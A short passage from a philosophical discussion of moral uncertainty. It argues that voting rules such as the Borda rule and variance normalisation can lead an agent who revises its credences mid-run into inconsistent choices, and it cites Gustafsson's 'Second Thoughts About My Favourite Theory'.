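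Votes without randomness have a milder version of the same problem. An agent that revises its credences halfway through a run and votes again may abandon the policy it started. For example, it could lie to the guard after the first vote, then decide against pushing after the second. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the Borda rule and variance normalisation can each lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the chooser takes seriously.
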